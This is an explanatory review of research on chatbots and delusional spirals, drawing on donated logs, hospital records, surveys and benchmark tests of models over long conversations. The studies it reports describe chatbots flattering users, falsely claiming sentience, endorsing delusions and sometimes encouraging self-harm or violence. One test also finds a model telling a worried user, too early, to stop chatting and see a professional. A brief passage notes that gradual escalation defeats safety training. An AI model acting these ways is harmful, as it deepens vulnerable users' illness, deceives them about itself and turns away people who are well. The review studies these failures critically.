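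*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man with a first episode of psychosis. Doctors had already diagnosed him and treated him for six weeks before his parents noticed him spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The illness clearly came first, so the chatbot can't have caused it, though it may have made his treatment harder.

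The case history with the fewest other plausible causes is still that of Østergaard's Danish patient, who also took no drugs and usually slept eight hours a night, according to his smartwatch. His recovery isn't clear evidence that the chatbot contributed to his illness, though, because his symptoms began to ease while he was still writing to ChatGPT from the ward and it was still confirming his delusions.

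### Nineteen users' chat logs

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 391,562 messages, far more than any clinician had. The 19 logs came from people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or from their families. Some participants answered a survey advertised between September 2025 and January 2026, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them. Journalists also referred some participants after corroborating the real events in their logs.

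The researchers read samples of the logs and settled on 28 codes, or labels for things a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to have feelings. There were too many messages to label by hand, so they had a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, apply the codes. It labelled 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking, and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as claiming or implying that the chatbot had feelings or consciousness. The paper gives the share of chatbot messages with signs of sycophancy as more than 80% in its text but more than 70% in a caption.

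The sycophancy figure needs careful reading because it includes messages that may not be sycophantic. The most common types were messages that gave the user or the conversation grand significance (37.5%) and messages that summarised what the user had just said (36.3%). Telling someone that his idea will be worth billions is clearly sycophantic, but good therapists also repeat a person's point to show that they have understood it, and doing so needn't make an answer less accurate.

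The labels are also rough. Agreement between the model and a majority of human raters was moderate, with a kappa of 0.57 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Most of the model's errors were labels that people thought did not belong. In a random sample of 280 items, it applied a label 49 times and the human majority only 25 times, so the true percentages may be much lower. For one code, whether a chatbot misrepresented its abilities, the model and the humans agreed little more than they would by chance. Moore and colleagues recommend the tool only for broad statistics or for finding messages for a person to read.

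A few users also account for much of the total, so a percentage of all messages mostly describes the heaviest users. One log contains 121,415 messages, almost a third of the total, while the shortest contains 125.

The content of the logs is more persuasive than the percentages. One user wrote a screenplay with a chatbot and fell in love with a character in it. An error in the chatbot's account of physics led another to believe he could see into the future, and he set out to notify space agencies. When a third offered articles as evidence against the chatbot's claims to be conscious, the chatbot dismissed them. All 19 users wrote as if their chatbot were sentient. Such exchanges occurred with GPT-5 as well as GPT-4o, although OpenAI had made GPT-5 less validating.

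Two people read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, so these counts are more reliable. They confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in 9.9%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages. Chatbots encouraged these thoughts in a third of cases according to the paper's introduction, but in 17% according to a later passage, which is close to the share in which they discouraged violence. One participant died by suicide. These are small numbers from a handful of people, but a product used by hundreds of millions should never encourage self-harm or violence.

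Romance and claims of sentience were more common in long conversations. After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long, on average, as after other messages. A chatbot that declares its love may keep people talking, or people who are already attached may write more and steer the conversation towards love. Moore and colleagues say their data fit both explanations. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do so within the next three messages, so the users were often leading.

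### Why the missing logs matter

Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, which made sense because they wanted to describe what happens in a delusional spiral. Because of this selection, all 19 users had delusional content in their logs, so we can't use the study to estimate how often people who feel harmed by a chatbot become deluded.

The more serious problem is the lack of a comparison group. Suppose another team collected 19 equally long logs from people who stayed well, and found that the chatbots flattered them in 78% of messages. Sycophancy would then be common in long chats generally, and couldn't by itself explain why some users became deluded. If the figure were 30%, sycophancy would seem a much more plausible explanation. Moore and colleagues' results are compatible with either outcome, and the researchers warn that their codes can't distinguish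 delusional conversations from ordinary ones. Schein's sample of American civilians from Chinese prisons had a similar limitation.

The researchers also had no diagnoses for most participants, so they could have missed an earlier illness. Only four participants gave their age or sex.

### The Human Line Project's 185 reports

The largest collection of accounts comes from a form on the Human Line Project's website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses reports submitted between August 2025 and February 2026. After duplicates and answers with too little detail were removed, 95 first-hand accounts and 90 second-hand ones remained, the latter mostly from parents, siblings, children and partners. Moore and colleagues recruited through the same group, and some people may be in both studies, so the two are not fully independent.

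Pairs of clinicians read each of the 185 reports and judged that 102 described delusions. In 50 of those 102, the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. The most common theme, found in 47 of the 102, was that the AI was conscious. Across all 185 reports, isolation, broken relationships and lost jobs were common, and 39 people went to hospital. Four relatives or friends described a death by suicide. The clinicians found only three reports in which a chatbot had challenged someone's beliefs, though people filling in a form about harm have little reason to mention such challenges.

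Only 86 reports gave a date for the start of the harm, mostly between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues mention the sycophantic update as a possible reason. They also note that ChatGPT began to remember earlier conversations that April, and that chatbot use was growing in any case.

The form could have produced a peak even if the number of people harmed each month was constant, because people are more likely to report something recent, especially when it is in the news. Suppose chatbots harmed 100 people in every month of 2025. If one in a hundred of those harmed in January used the form after it opened in August, and one in ten of those harmed in June did, the data would contain one case from January and ten from June.

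### What users and relatives reported

The two kinds of account differ a great deal.

| Feature | First-hand reports (95) | Second-hand reports (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48% | 62% |
| Loss of insight | 22% | 60% |
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Relationship breakdown | 19% | 48% |
| Suspected first mental illness | 32% | 59% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 55% | 9% |
| Chatbot validated beliefs | 38% | 26% |
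| Admission to hospital | 20% | 22% |

Some of these gaps are easy to understand. People who have lost insight, the ability to recognise that their beliefs may be mistaken or part of an illness, seldom report losing it. Relatives may have reported less validation because they had never read the chats. Morrin and colleagues suggest that relatives may also have written about more severe cases. That may be partly right, but the two groups reported almost the same rate of hospital admission.

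The questions probably account for much of the rest. The form for relatives had a direct question about whether the person had become isolated, and it listed "Psychosis" and "Delusions" among the harms to tick. It had no question about earlier diagnoses, so the 9% figure mostly counts relatives who mentioned one unprompted. More than half of the people writing about themselves reported a previous psychiatric diagnosis. A clinician who reads a relative's account that doesn't mention past illness may well conclude that the illness was new.

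Telling induction from amplification depends partly on whether a report describes a first illness or the worsening of an old one. The raters judged that 83 reports described a suspected first illness and 21 a worsening, whereas the Vanderbilt clinicians found that most of their 28 patients had worsened. The raters also often disagreed on this question. They gave the same answer in 74% of reports, but they would have done so in about 60% by chance, so kappa was only 0.35, compared with 0.52 for delusions. These figures don't suggest that the raters were careless, because a few paragraphs written months later by an upset relative often don't contain the answer.

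### What a collection of volunteers can establish

Morrin and colleagues describe their results as "preliminary signal detection". The idea comes from drug safety, where regulators collect reports of suspected side effects without first establishing that the drug caused them. Many similar reports show regulators what to investigate. The chatbot reports are useful in the same way. They give clinicians good reason to ask new patients about chatbots, and researchers reason to study flattery, claims of sentience and very long conversations.

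The logs also prove, regardless of users' medical histories, that chatbots claimed to be sentient and sometimes encouraged violent thoughts. A later newspaper story or support group can influence a person's memory of a message from early 2025, but not the logged message itself.

Volunteered reports can't establish how often chatbot users develop delusions. The 102 reports of delusions are 55% of the accounts the researchers analysed, not of all chatbot users or even of those harmed, and collecting another thousand reports in the same way wouldn't reveal either share. The reports also can't identify a cause, because that would require knowing how similar people fare when they use chatbots less or use less agreeable ones.

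Publicity makes the count even harder to interpret, because it can both produce false reports and uncover real cases. Østergaard's patient told the doctors who admitted him that some of his ideas had come up in conversations with ChatGPT, but nobody followed this up. About six months after leaving hospital, he read a newspaper article about American cases that said the reporter had been unable to find any in Denmark. He contacted the reporter, and his psychiatrist read the log only after that.

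## Tests of chatbots over long conversations

The donated chat logs show what chatbots told people who came to harm, but not whether another chatbot would have answered differently. Researchers can test this by sending identical messages to several models. They can also vary how much conversation comes before a message, to see whether replies get worse in longer chats.

### How a delusional spiral could build up

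Suppose the invented patient Anna tells her chatbot that the number on her bus ticket seems meant for her. The chatbot was trained using people's ratings of answers, and raters tend to prefer agreement. It is therefore a little too likely to call the number intriguing rather than a coincidence.

Each time Anna writes, the software gives the model the conversation so far, including the model's own replies, and the model predicts a suitable continuation. If its last three replies treated bus tickets as messages, a fourth that does so is a natural continuation. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, point out that the first ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words, so it soon lost the start of a conversation. Some current models can take in over a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. People who want to defeat a model's safety training already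 exploit its tendency to build on its own earlier replies. They start with harmless requests and escalate gradually, and a deluded user could do the same by accident.

Some chatbots also carry memories from one chat to the next, so Anna's theory from one day carries over to the next. Without memory, she would start afresh each morning, and the model might well tell her that a bus ticket has no special meaning.

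Meanwhile, Anna grows more confident. Say she gives her idea a 1% chance of being true, and assumes the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one. Each agreement then doubles her odds. After seven agreements she thinks the idea is more likely true than not, and after ten she is 91% sure. Her arithmetic is correct, but she is wrong to treat the agreement as evidence, because the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the idea was true.

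Chandra and colleagues built a formal model in which even a perfectly rational user can spiral in a similar way. Restricting the simulated chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still pick only the facts that supported the user's idea. This shows that a user doesn't have to be stupid or sick to spiral, but it doesn't show how often this happens to real people, who also talk to family and flatmates.

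*Technological folie à deux* (2025), named after the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share, tested the feedback loop between user and chatbot with simulated users instead of people. In 300 simulations with GPT-4o-mini, paranoia in the simulated user raised paranoia in the chatbot, and vice versa.

### Who influenced whom in the real logs

Mehta and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the same loop in 390,447 real messages. These came from 19 people, apparently the same 19 whose logs the previous section described. A language model labelled 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion, almost twice the share for the users' messages. The researchers then asked how well earlier delusional messages predicted later ones. In simplified form, their equation for the user is:

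log-odds that the user's next message is delusional = *a* + *b*₁*C* + *b*₂*U*

Log-odds are a way of writing a probability that lets separate influences add up. Here *a* is the person's usual level, *C* is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's delusional messages, and *U* is that of the user's own. The *b* terms set how strong each influence is. A second equation of the same form predicts the chatbot's next message. Each influence builds up and fades according to a simple rule:

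influence now = e^(−λ) × (influence before + number of new delusional messages)

A large λ means an influence fades fast. The multipliers below follow from the paper's average estimates and show how much one delusional message raises the odds of another.

| Influence | Effect on the odds for the next message | Effect on the odds for the third message | Average influence across the logs (log-odds) |
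|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | × 3.5 | × 1.06 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | × 1.7 | × 1.10 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | × 2.1 | × 1.5 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | × 2.6 | × 1.7 | 1.09 |

If the chatbot had a 10% chance of endorsing a delusion, one delusional message from the user would raise that to about 28% for the next reply, but the effect would nearly vanish by the third. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker at first but faded more slowly. The largest influence overall was that of the chatbot's earlier replies on its later ones. So users tended to start delusional passages and chatbots to keep them going. The equations fitted the logs much worse when the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user.

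Mehta and colleagues call this support for a feedback loop, but accept that prediction does not prove causation. The difference could be large here. If Anna became manic over one evening, her messages would grow more delusional for hours, and a chatbot that mirrored her would follow. The equations give each person a fixed usual level, so they would probably count some of her mania as influence between her and the chatbot. The labels may add to the problem. The labelling model was given the three messages before each one, so it might have counted a neutral "tell me more" as delusional because of what the chatbot had just said. About a third of the user messages that it labelled delusional were not, according to most human raters.

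The finding about the chatbot's own replies is easier to believe, because a model takes its earlier replies as input. It also suggests a practical test of whether a model can recover after a bad reply.

### One message at a time

The best-known test of chatbots and psychosis used no earlier conversation. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (Shen, Hamati and colleagues, 2026) appeared in JAMA Psychiatry. The researchers, who included the Columbia psychiatrist Girgis, wrote 79 messages containing psychotic symptoms, based on an interview that clinicians use to detect a risk of psychosis, and 79 control messages without symptoms. On 28 and 29 August 2025 they sent all 158 to each of three versions of ChatGPT. Clinicians, working blind, rated the 474 replies as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate.

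According to the preprint, the odds of an inappropriate reply were 9 times as high for psychotic messages as for control messages with GPT-5, 14 times as high with GPT-4o and 43 times as high with the free version. The ranges of uncertainty were wide and overlapped. An analysis of all three versions together put the free version's figure at 26, which became a headline in Dolan (2026), *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*. That headline treats a ratio of odds as a ratio of risks. If 5% of replies to control messages were inappropriate, multiplying the odds by 26 would raise the share to 58%, which is about 12 times the risk and still very bad.

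The study's main strength is its control messages, which provide the comparison that the donated logs lack. However, a first message, though easiest to test, is probably not the most dangerous point in a conversation. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* reports that the researchers themselves called for work on "conversational reinforcement effects".

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) uses a script in which an invented user, who is stressed, lonely and short of sleep, sends one message a day for 30 days. On day 2 he asks whether his phone is listening to him, because the adverts match his conversations. On day 12 he wonders whether algorithms have manipulated his co-workers, who all seem to hold similar opinions. Plenty of healthy people ask such things, and a sensible answer to either message would look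 fine in a test, because only the sequence suggests that he is becoming ill.

The researchers sent this script to 15 models in November and December 2025, and four trained psychology students rated every reply. Claude Haiku 4.5 first described the user's state in clinical terms on day 3, Claude Opus 4.5 on day 5, GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7 and GPT-4o on day 22. DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4 and both versions of Gemini 2.5 never did. Models that recognised the problem didn't always respond usefully. Neither version of GPT-5.1 ever suggested that the user take a break from the chatbot.

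Sterna and colleagues also count it as a failure when a chatbot reacts too early. By day 3, when the user had only lost sleep over online tracking, Haiku was already advising him to stop talking to it and see a professional. Since few people who worry about online tracking are developing psychosis, a chatbot that reacts this early will mostly send away people who are well.

### When a longer history helped

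Nicholls and colleagues tested whether models could recover from a conversation that had already gone wrong. In September 2025 a researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5. By the end the chatbot was calling itself "Anima", claiming to be conscious and helping Lee record evidence that reality is a computer simulation.

On 16 December 2025 the researchers gave this transcript to five models, formatted so that the chatbot's replies appeared to be each model's own. Then they added a new message from Lee, such as a plan to stop his psychiatric medication. Each model answered 12 such messages once with no history, once after the first 50 turns and once after all 116. It answered four more messages only after the full history. Raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 for risk, such as accepting or adding to the delusion, and from 0 to 3 for safety, such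 as questioning the delusion or suggesting outside help. They did not know which model had written the reply.

GPT-4o's risk score rose steadily, from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116, and its safety score fell from 0.71 to 0.15. The test used the original May 2024 version, so the sycophantic update of April 2025 can't explain the result. Gemini 3 Pro's risk score rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast already had a risk score of 1.65 with no history. When Lee described a malevolent being in his mirror, Grok produced instructions to drive an iron nail through the glass while reciting a psalm backwards.

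GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 became safer as the conversation history grew. After 50 turns, GPT-5.2's safety score had risen from 1.71 to 2.71 and its risk score had fallen from 0.33 to 0.04. Claude's safety score rose from 1.96 to 2.79, then fell to 2.47 with the full transcript. A likely reason for the improvement is that Lee's first message could be philosophy or fiction when read alone, but 50 turns of such messages look like an illness. GPT-5.2 cited Lee's earlier statements as warning signs and apologised for replies that had encouraged him.

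Gemini's replies suggest that medical knowledge is not enough to stop a chatbot from reinforcing delusions. It urged Lee to keep taking his mood stabilisers, but told him they protected his ability to catalogue glitches in the simulation. When the researchers revealed that the conversation was a safety test, it correctly described how it had reinforced his delusions.

These results all come from one invented conversation, and mostly from one reply per model to each message. The longer transcript was also more delusional, and the experiment included no 116-turn conversation on an ordinary subject such as gardening for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of length from that of content.

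### Real conversations, replayed

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead. It took 589 passages of up to about 20 messages from the logs of 18 people who had reported psychological harm. At each user message, the researchers gave the model being tested the original conversation up to that point. GPT-5.1 then scored the model's reply for 16 kinds of behaviour, and agreed only moderately with human raters. The researchers used prices from 5 May 2026 to cost their runs, so the scores below date from about then. The percentage for each behaviour comes from passages chosen for that behaviour.

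| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Misrepresented itself as sentient | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 24.2% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |
| Replies in the original logs | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |

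The last row unfairly makes every model look like a great improvement. The researchers picked most of these passages because the original chatbot had behaved badly in them, so even the same chatbot would usually do better on a second try. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, endorsed delusions less than half as often when it answered the same messages again. The original chatbots may also have had memories and hidden instructions that the replay left out. It is safer to compare the models with one another.

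That comparison shows large differences between models and no steady progress. GPT-5.4 did far better than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo. A small model from the Chinese Qwen family rarely endorsed delusions, yet it discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of replies.

Longer conversations made GPT-5.4 behave worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. They also estimated that every 100 extra messages added about four percentage points to the rate of delusional behaviour, even after allowing for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way.

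This seems to conflict with the result for GPT-5.2, which became safer with more history. The two results may not be comparable, because the models and scoring methods differed. The content of the extra messages may also matter. Lee's transcript was full of warning signs, while hundreds of messages from a real person's chat might bury a suicidal remark among ordinary talk. If content does matter, the advice to test models on "long conversations" is too vague, because the result will depend on which conversations the testers choose.

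Scores on single messages can be much more reassuring. In December 2025, Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 responded appropriately to 99.3% of requests involving clear risk. In the replayed conversations, the same model discouraged self-harm about half the time. The two figures measure different things, because a reply can be appropriate without discouraging self-harm, but the gap is still large enough to matter.

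### Models released since the summer of 2026

Newer models, about which there is less evidence, have since replaced most of those in the table. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, describes tests in which the danger is apparent only from the conversation as a whole. OpenAI reports significant gains on all of them. However, these tests concern self-harm and violence, and a model could handle both well and still agree that Anna has a message for humanity. OpenAI's *GPT-5 sensitive conversations* explains that the company has had a separate test for signs of delusions, psychosis or mania since it updated GPT-5 in October 2025. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 behaved similarly to Opus 4.8 over several turns of harmful requests.

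*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest independent test. It used 48,540 simulated conversations with ten leading models, which avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the relevant evaluations. But that figure averages over topics as different as privacy, learning and physical health, and each conversation lasted only six turns, so it is weak evidence of how models would handle a delusion that grows over weeks.

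Most researchers also test models through an API, a direct connection for programmers, while the public uses an app or website. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared the API with the ordinary chat window in 56 conversations of 20 turns each and found large differences, so a good score through the API is weak evidence about the product that Anna uses. In the chat window, ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o did, though it still behaved badly at times.

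### Why a better reply may not mean a healthier user

In most of these tests, the user follows a script. The man in the 30-day script gets worse on schedule, whatever the chatbot tells him. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) also plans the decline in advance, with the first delusional ideas in turns 4 to 6 and fixed beliefs by turns 7 to 9. Such a test can show whether a chatbot goes along with a delusion or questions it, but not whether its replies affect the illness, because the script has already set how the illness develops.

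Letting a second language model play the user only partly solves this. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) describes a simulated 50-year-old former teacher with religious delusions who talks to a chatbot with and without an added step for recognising delusional beliefs. With the step, the chatbot had correctly identified her delusional beliefs twelve times by the 13th turn. In both conversations, she eventually planned to take her mother out of a medical facility against medical advice. This is one example, and it may reflect the instructions given to the simulated user more than anything about people. But it shows that a chatbot can do better on a test while the simulated user behaves much as before.

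Researchers also have to decide in advance which replies count as good, and clinicians don't fully know which ones are. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion, the obvious response, often fails. Nicholls and colleagues praise GPT-5.2's firmness but suspect that its long, formal answers could feel like rejection to someone who had come to trust it. Claude's replies were much warmer, which might persuade a user to accept help or might deepen the user's attachment to it. Trials with real participants can test some of these effects, though no ethical trial could try to induce a delusion. None of these tests would record whether a user who dislikes being challenged switches to a more agreeable chatbot.

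## Hospital records and company counts: how common chatbot-linked psychosis is

Estimating how common chatbot-linked psychosis is requires a count of cases and a count of the population they came from. Donated logs and scripted tests can't supply both, though they can show how chatbots reply to someone who is losing touch with reality. Researchers at two hospital systems have tried to get both counts from patients' records, and OpenAI has published estimates for its own users.

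### What Danish doctors wrote in their notes

Østergaard, Sidse Godske Olsen and Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen carried out the first search, which covered the psychiatric service of the Central Denmark Region, home to about 1.4 million people. Petrova (2026) describes their method in *AI and mental health*. Between September 2022 and June 2025, staff wrote more than ten million notes about nearly 54,000 patients. The researchers searched these notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings, which they collected by asking ChatGPT how people mistype its name. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen read the notes independently and discussed disagreements until they agreed.

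The researchers judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the 126 patients. Delusions had worsened in 11 of them. In six cases the chatbot seemed to have worsened suicidal thoughts, or the patient had asked it about ways to self-harm. Five patients with eating disorders had used it to fixate on calories. Thirty-two patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

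The 38 patients are 0.07% of everyone treated, and the 11 with worse delusions are 0.02%. Many other cases must be missing from the notes, because doctors in the region don't routinely ask about chatbots. A case could be found only if the patient brought up chatbots and someone mentioned them in the notes. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites estimates that roughly 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for their mental health, based on general surveys in Germany and Britain and on samples of American chatbot users. The Danish notes mention a chatbot for one patient in 430. Even if only a tenth of the patients had used one, about 98% of those users would be missing from the notes. Part of this gap exists because the study period began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

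The recorded cases are also skewed towards harm, because doctors have more reason to record that ChatGPT called a patient a prophet than that it helped him plan a holiday. Researchers therefore can't conclude from the figure of 38 in 126 that chatbots harm 30% of the patients who use them.

Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg", and the notes surely missed some harm. But nobody knows how many of the 38 are coincidences, so multiplying them to account for missed cases would not give a reliable total.

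Aarhus University's *New research* reports that the number of notes describing possible harm rose clearly over the period. Østergaard thinks part of the increase comes from staff becoming more aware of the technology. More patients were also using chatbots, which would have raised the number even if the risk to each user had stayed the same. Publicity about "AI psychosis" can't explain much of the rise, because the records end in June 2025, soon after the first widely read press stories. Østergaard's colleagues may have been alert earlier than most doctors, though, since he had published his warning in 2023. A partial check would be to count notes about harmless chatbot use over the same months. If those rose just as fast, growing use and attention could explain the increase.

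### Twenty-eight patients at Vanderbilt

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched their own records after noticing more patients with delusions about AI. That makes the hospital a slightly unusual choice, since one that had noticed nothing would have had less reason to look. Their study covers 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, Psychiatric News reports. The researchers searched for words such as "AI" and "ChatGPT" and kept only patients with a primary diagnosis that included psychosis, according to the preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*. Three raters then read the notes.

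This left 73 patients. The raters classified 28 as having AI psychosis, meaning that a chatbot seemed to have made their symptoms worse. Another 17 had used chatbots for unrelated purposes, such as finding recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes did not mention chatbot use.

The 28 patients with AI psychosis are 0.013% of the total, or about one in 7,700. That total includes people treated for any mental health problem, and most of them were never likely to become psychotic. A more useful figure would be how many psychotic patients who used chatbots got worse because of them, but nobody asked every patient about chatbots. Iris Sommer, a psychiatric researcher who was not involved in the study, found the number of cases surprisingly small and urged caution about the term "AI psychosis", according to a Korean article, *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026).

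The count also depends on how thorough the notes were. A man who believed that an AI was controlling him would go into the first group if a doctor had recorded his chatbot use, and into the third if not. The number of cases would double if everyone in the third group had been talking to chatbots that encouraged them. But it may be that none of them had, since people can have delusions about AI without using it.

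Patients with AI psychosis were most often experiencing psychosis for the first time, according to a Russian news report, *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* (Лищук, 2026), which gives first-episode figures for all three groups.

| Group | Patients | In a first episode |
|---|---|---|
| AI psychosis | 28 | 60.7% |
| Unrelated chatbot use | 17 | 17.6% |
| Delusions about AI, no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 28.5% |

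The raters classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 of the 28 cases (64.3%), as the object of the delusion in six, and as a catalyst, the category closest to induction, in only three. The cases therefore give little evidence that chatbots were making healthy people ill.

These two results are compatible because a first episode rarely begins suddenly. People often have milder symptoms for months beforehand, such as odd suspicions or a feeling that ordinary events have a special meaning. A patient can therefore be having a first episode and still have had symptoms before the chatbot became involved. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people at this stage are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them, which she thinks makes them vulnerable to a chatbot.

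She may well be right, but the same hunger for answers would produce this result even if chatbots did no harm. People in the early stages of psychosis would turn to chatbots more often than people who had been ill for years, so their notes would mention chatbots more often. Another possible reason, Lee suggests, is that doctors interview first-episode patients for longer and so learn more about their habits. Age could also matter. Лищук reports that the patients with AI psychosis were younger than the others, and both first episodes and heavy chatbot use are presumably more common among the young.

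The groups are also small. If two of the 17 first-episode patients in the AI psychosis group turned out to have been ill before, the difference from the third group would no longer be statistically significant.

Psychiatric News reports that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and that the researchers connect this with the model's sycophancy. Most of the cases would probably have come then anyway, because the months after the release make up more than half of the study period and far more people were using chatbots by then. Only 15 of the 28 cases matched the search term "ChatGPT", so some of the other 13 may have involved a different company's chatbot.

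### A survey of young adults

Hospital records cover only people in treatment. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) looked for a link between AI use and psychosis risk in a wider group. In July 2025 they surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires, and analysed 952 responses. Participants answered 21 screening questions about early signs of psychosis and how much these distressed them. Anyone who scored 20 or more was counted as at elevated risk.

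Of the 846 people who had used a chatbot or similar AI tool, 241 (28%) were in the elevated-risk group. Far fewer will ever develop a psychotic illness. A high score means only that a clinician would be more likely than usual to find cause for concern.

People at elevated risk were no more likely than others to have tried AI, but they were more likely to use chatbots several times a day. One participant did not answer this question, leaving 845.

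| | Several times a day | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| Elevated risk | 53 | 188 |
| Low risk | 60 | 544 |

The odds ratio, which measures how strongly the two things go together, is

(53 × 544) / (60 × 188) = 2.56

A newspaper could describe this table in two ways. Among people at elevated risk, 22% used chatbots several times a day, compared with 10% of the rest. Among people who used chatbots several times a day, 47% were at elevated risk, compared with 26% of the rest. The first description suggests that symptoms lead to heavy use, and the second that heavy use leads to symptoms. Both come from the same four numbers, and the odds ratio is 2.56 either way, so we can't tell from the table which came first. A shared cause, such as loneliness, could also explain the link. Buck and Maheux accept all of this and call for research that follows people over time.

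Their abstract also lists using AI for more than 30 minutes among the differences between the groups, but the detailed results don't support this. Typical sessions lasted more than 30 minutes for 13.3% of the elevated-risk group and 10.4% of the low-risk group, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Many of the published cases involve very long conversations, and the 30-minute cutoff is a poor test of whether these are linked to risk, because it puts a person who chats for 40 minutes in the same category as one who chats for 16 hours.

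The survey also asked about beliefs that resemble delusions. In the elevated-risk group, 24% agreed that AI helps them make sense of secret messages meant only for them, compared with 7% of the low-risk group. Between 13% and 31% of the elevated-risk group agreed with each of the 16 statements of this kind. These figures don't measure delusions, since people can agree with a statement in an online survey without holding it as a fixed belief. Some of the statements are also partly true or arguable. A chatbot with a memory does, in a sense, interact with people differently because of who they are, and many healthy people think that powerful people want to use AI to control the world. More low-risk than elevated-risk participants agreed with that last statement (89 against 74), because the low-risk group was much larger.

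These beliefs are also linked to the risk score partly because the questions overlap. The screening test asks about unusual thoughts, and the new questions ask about unusual thoughts involving AI. Someone prone to such thoughts will tend to score highly on both, even if a chatbot has never influenced them.

### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI has far more data than any hospital. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, it estimated how many weekly users showed signs of three kinds of trouble.

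| What the messages contained | Weekly users | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The user figure for suicide covers only explicit signs, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some users appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once.

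Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* calculated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users was about 560,000 people, and described them as turning to the chatbot for mental health help. But OpenAI counted people whose messages contained certain signs, whether or not they wanted help. For example, someone who writes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts may only want to stop the aircraft rather than get mental health help.

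A flag is not a diagnosis either, since no clinician examined these users. The company says it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the dangerous conversations. With a rare condition, even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than real cases. In an invented example, 300 of every million users are psychotic or manic in a given week. A system that correctly flags 240 of them and wrongly flags 460 of the other 999,700 people will report a rate of 0.07%, although about two-thirds of the people it flagged are well. A reported rate of 0.07% could also be too low. If the system flagged no healthy people but missed half of those who were ill, the true rate would be 0.14%.

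The figure also doesn't measure the effect of using ChatGPT. It could include anyone who was already ill and wrote about their symptoms. The psychiatrist Ragy Girgis estimates that about 1% of people develop schizophrenia, which implies that ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users include a great many with a psychotic illness. The fact that 0.07% is well below 1% doesn't show that ChatGPT protects people, because most people with schizophrenia are not in an emergency in any given week, and some who are would not mention it to a chatbot.

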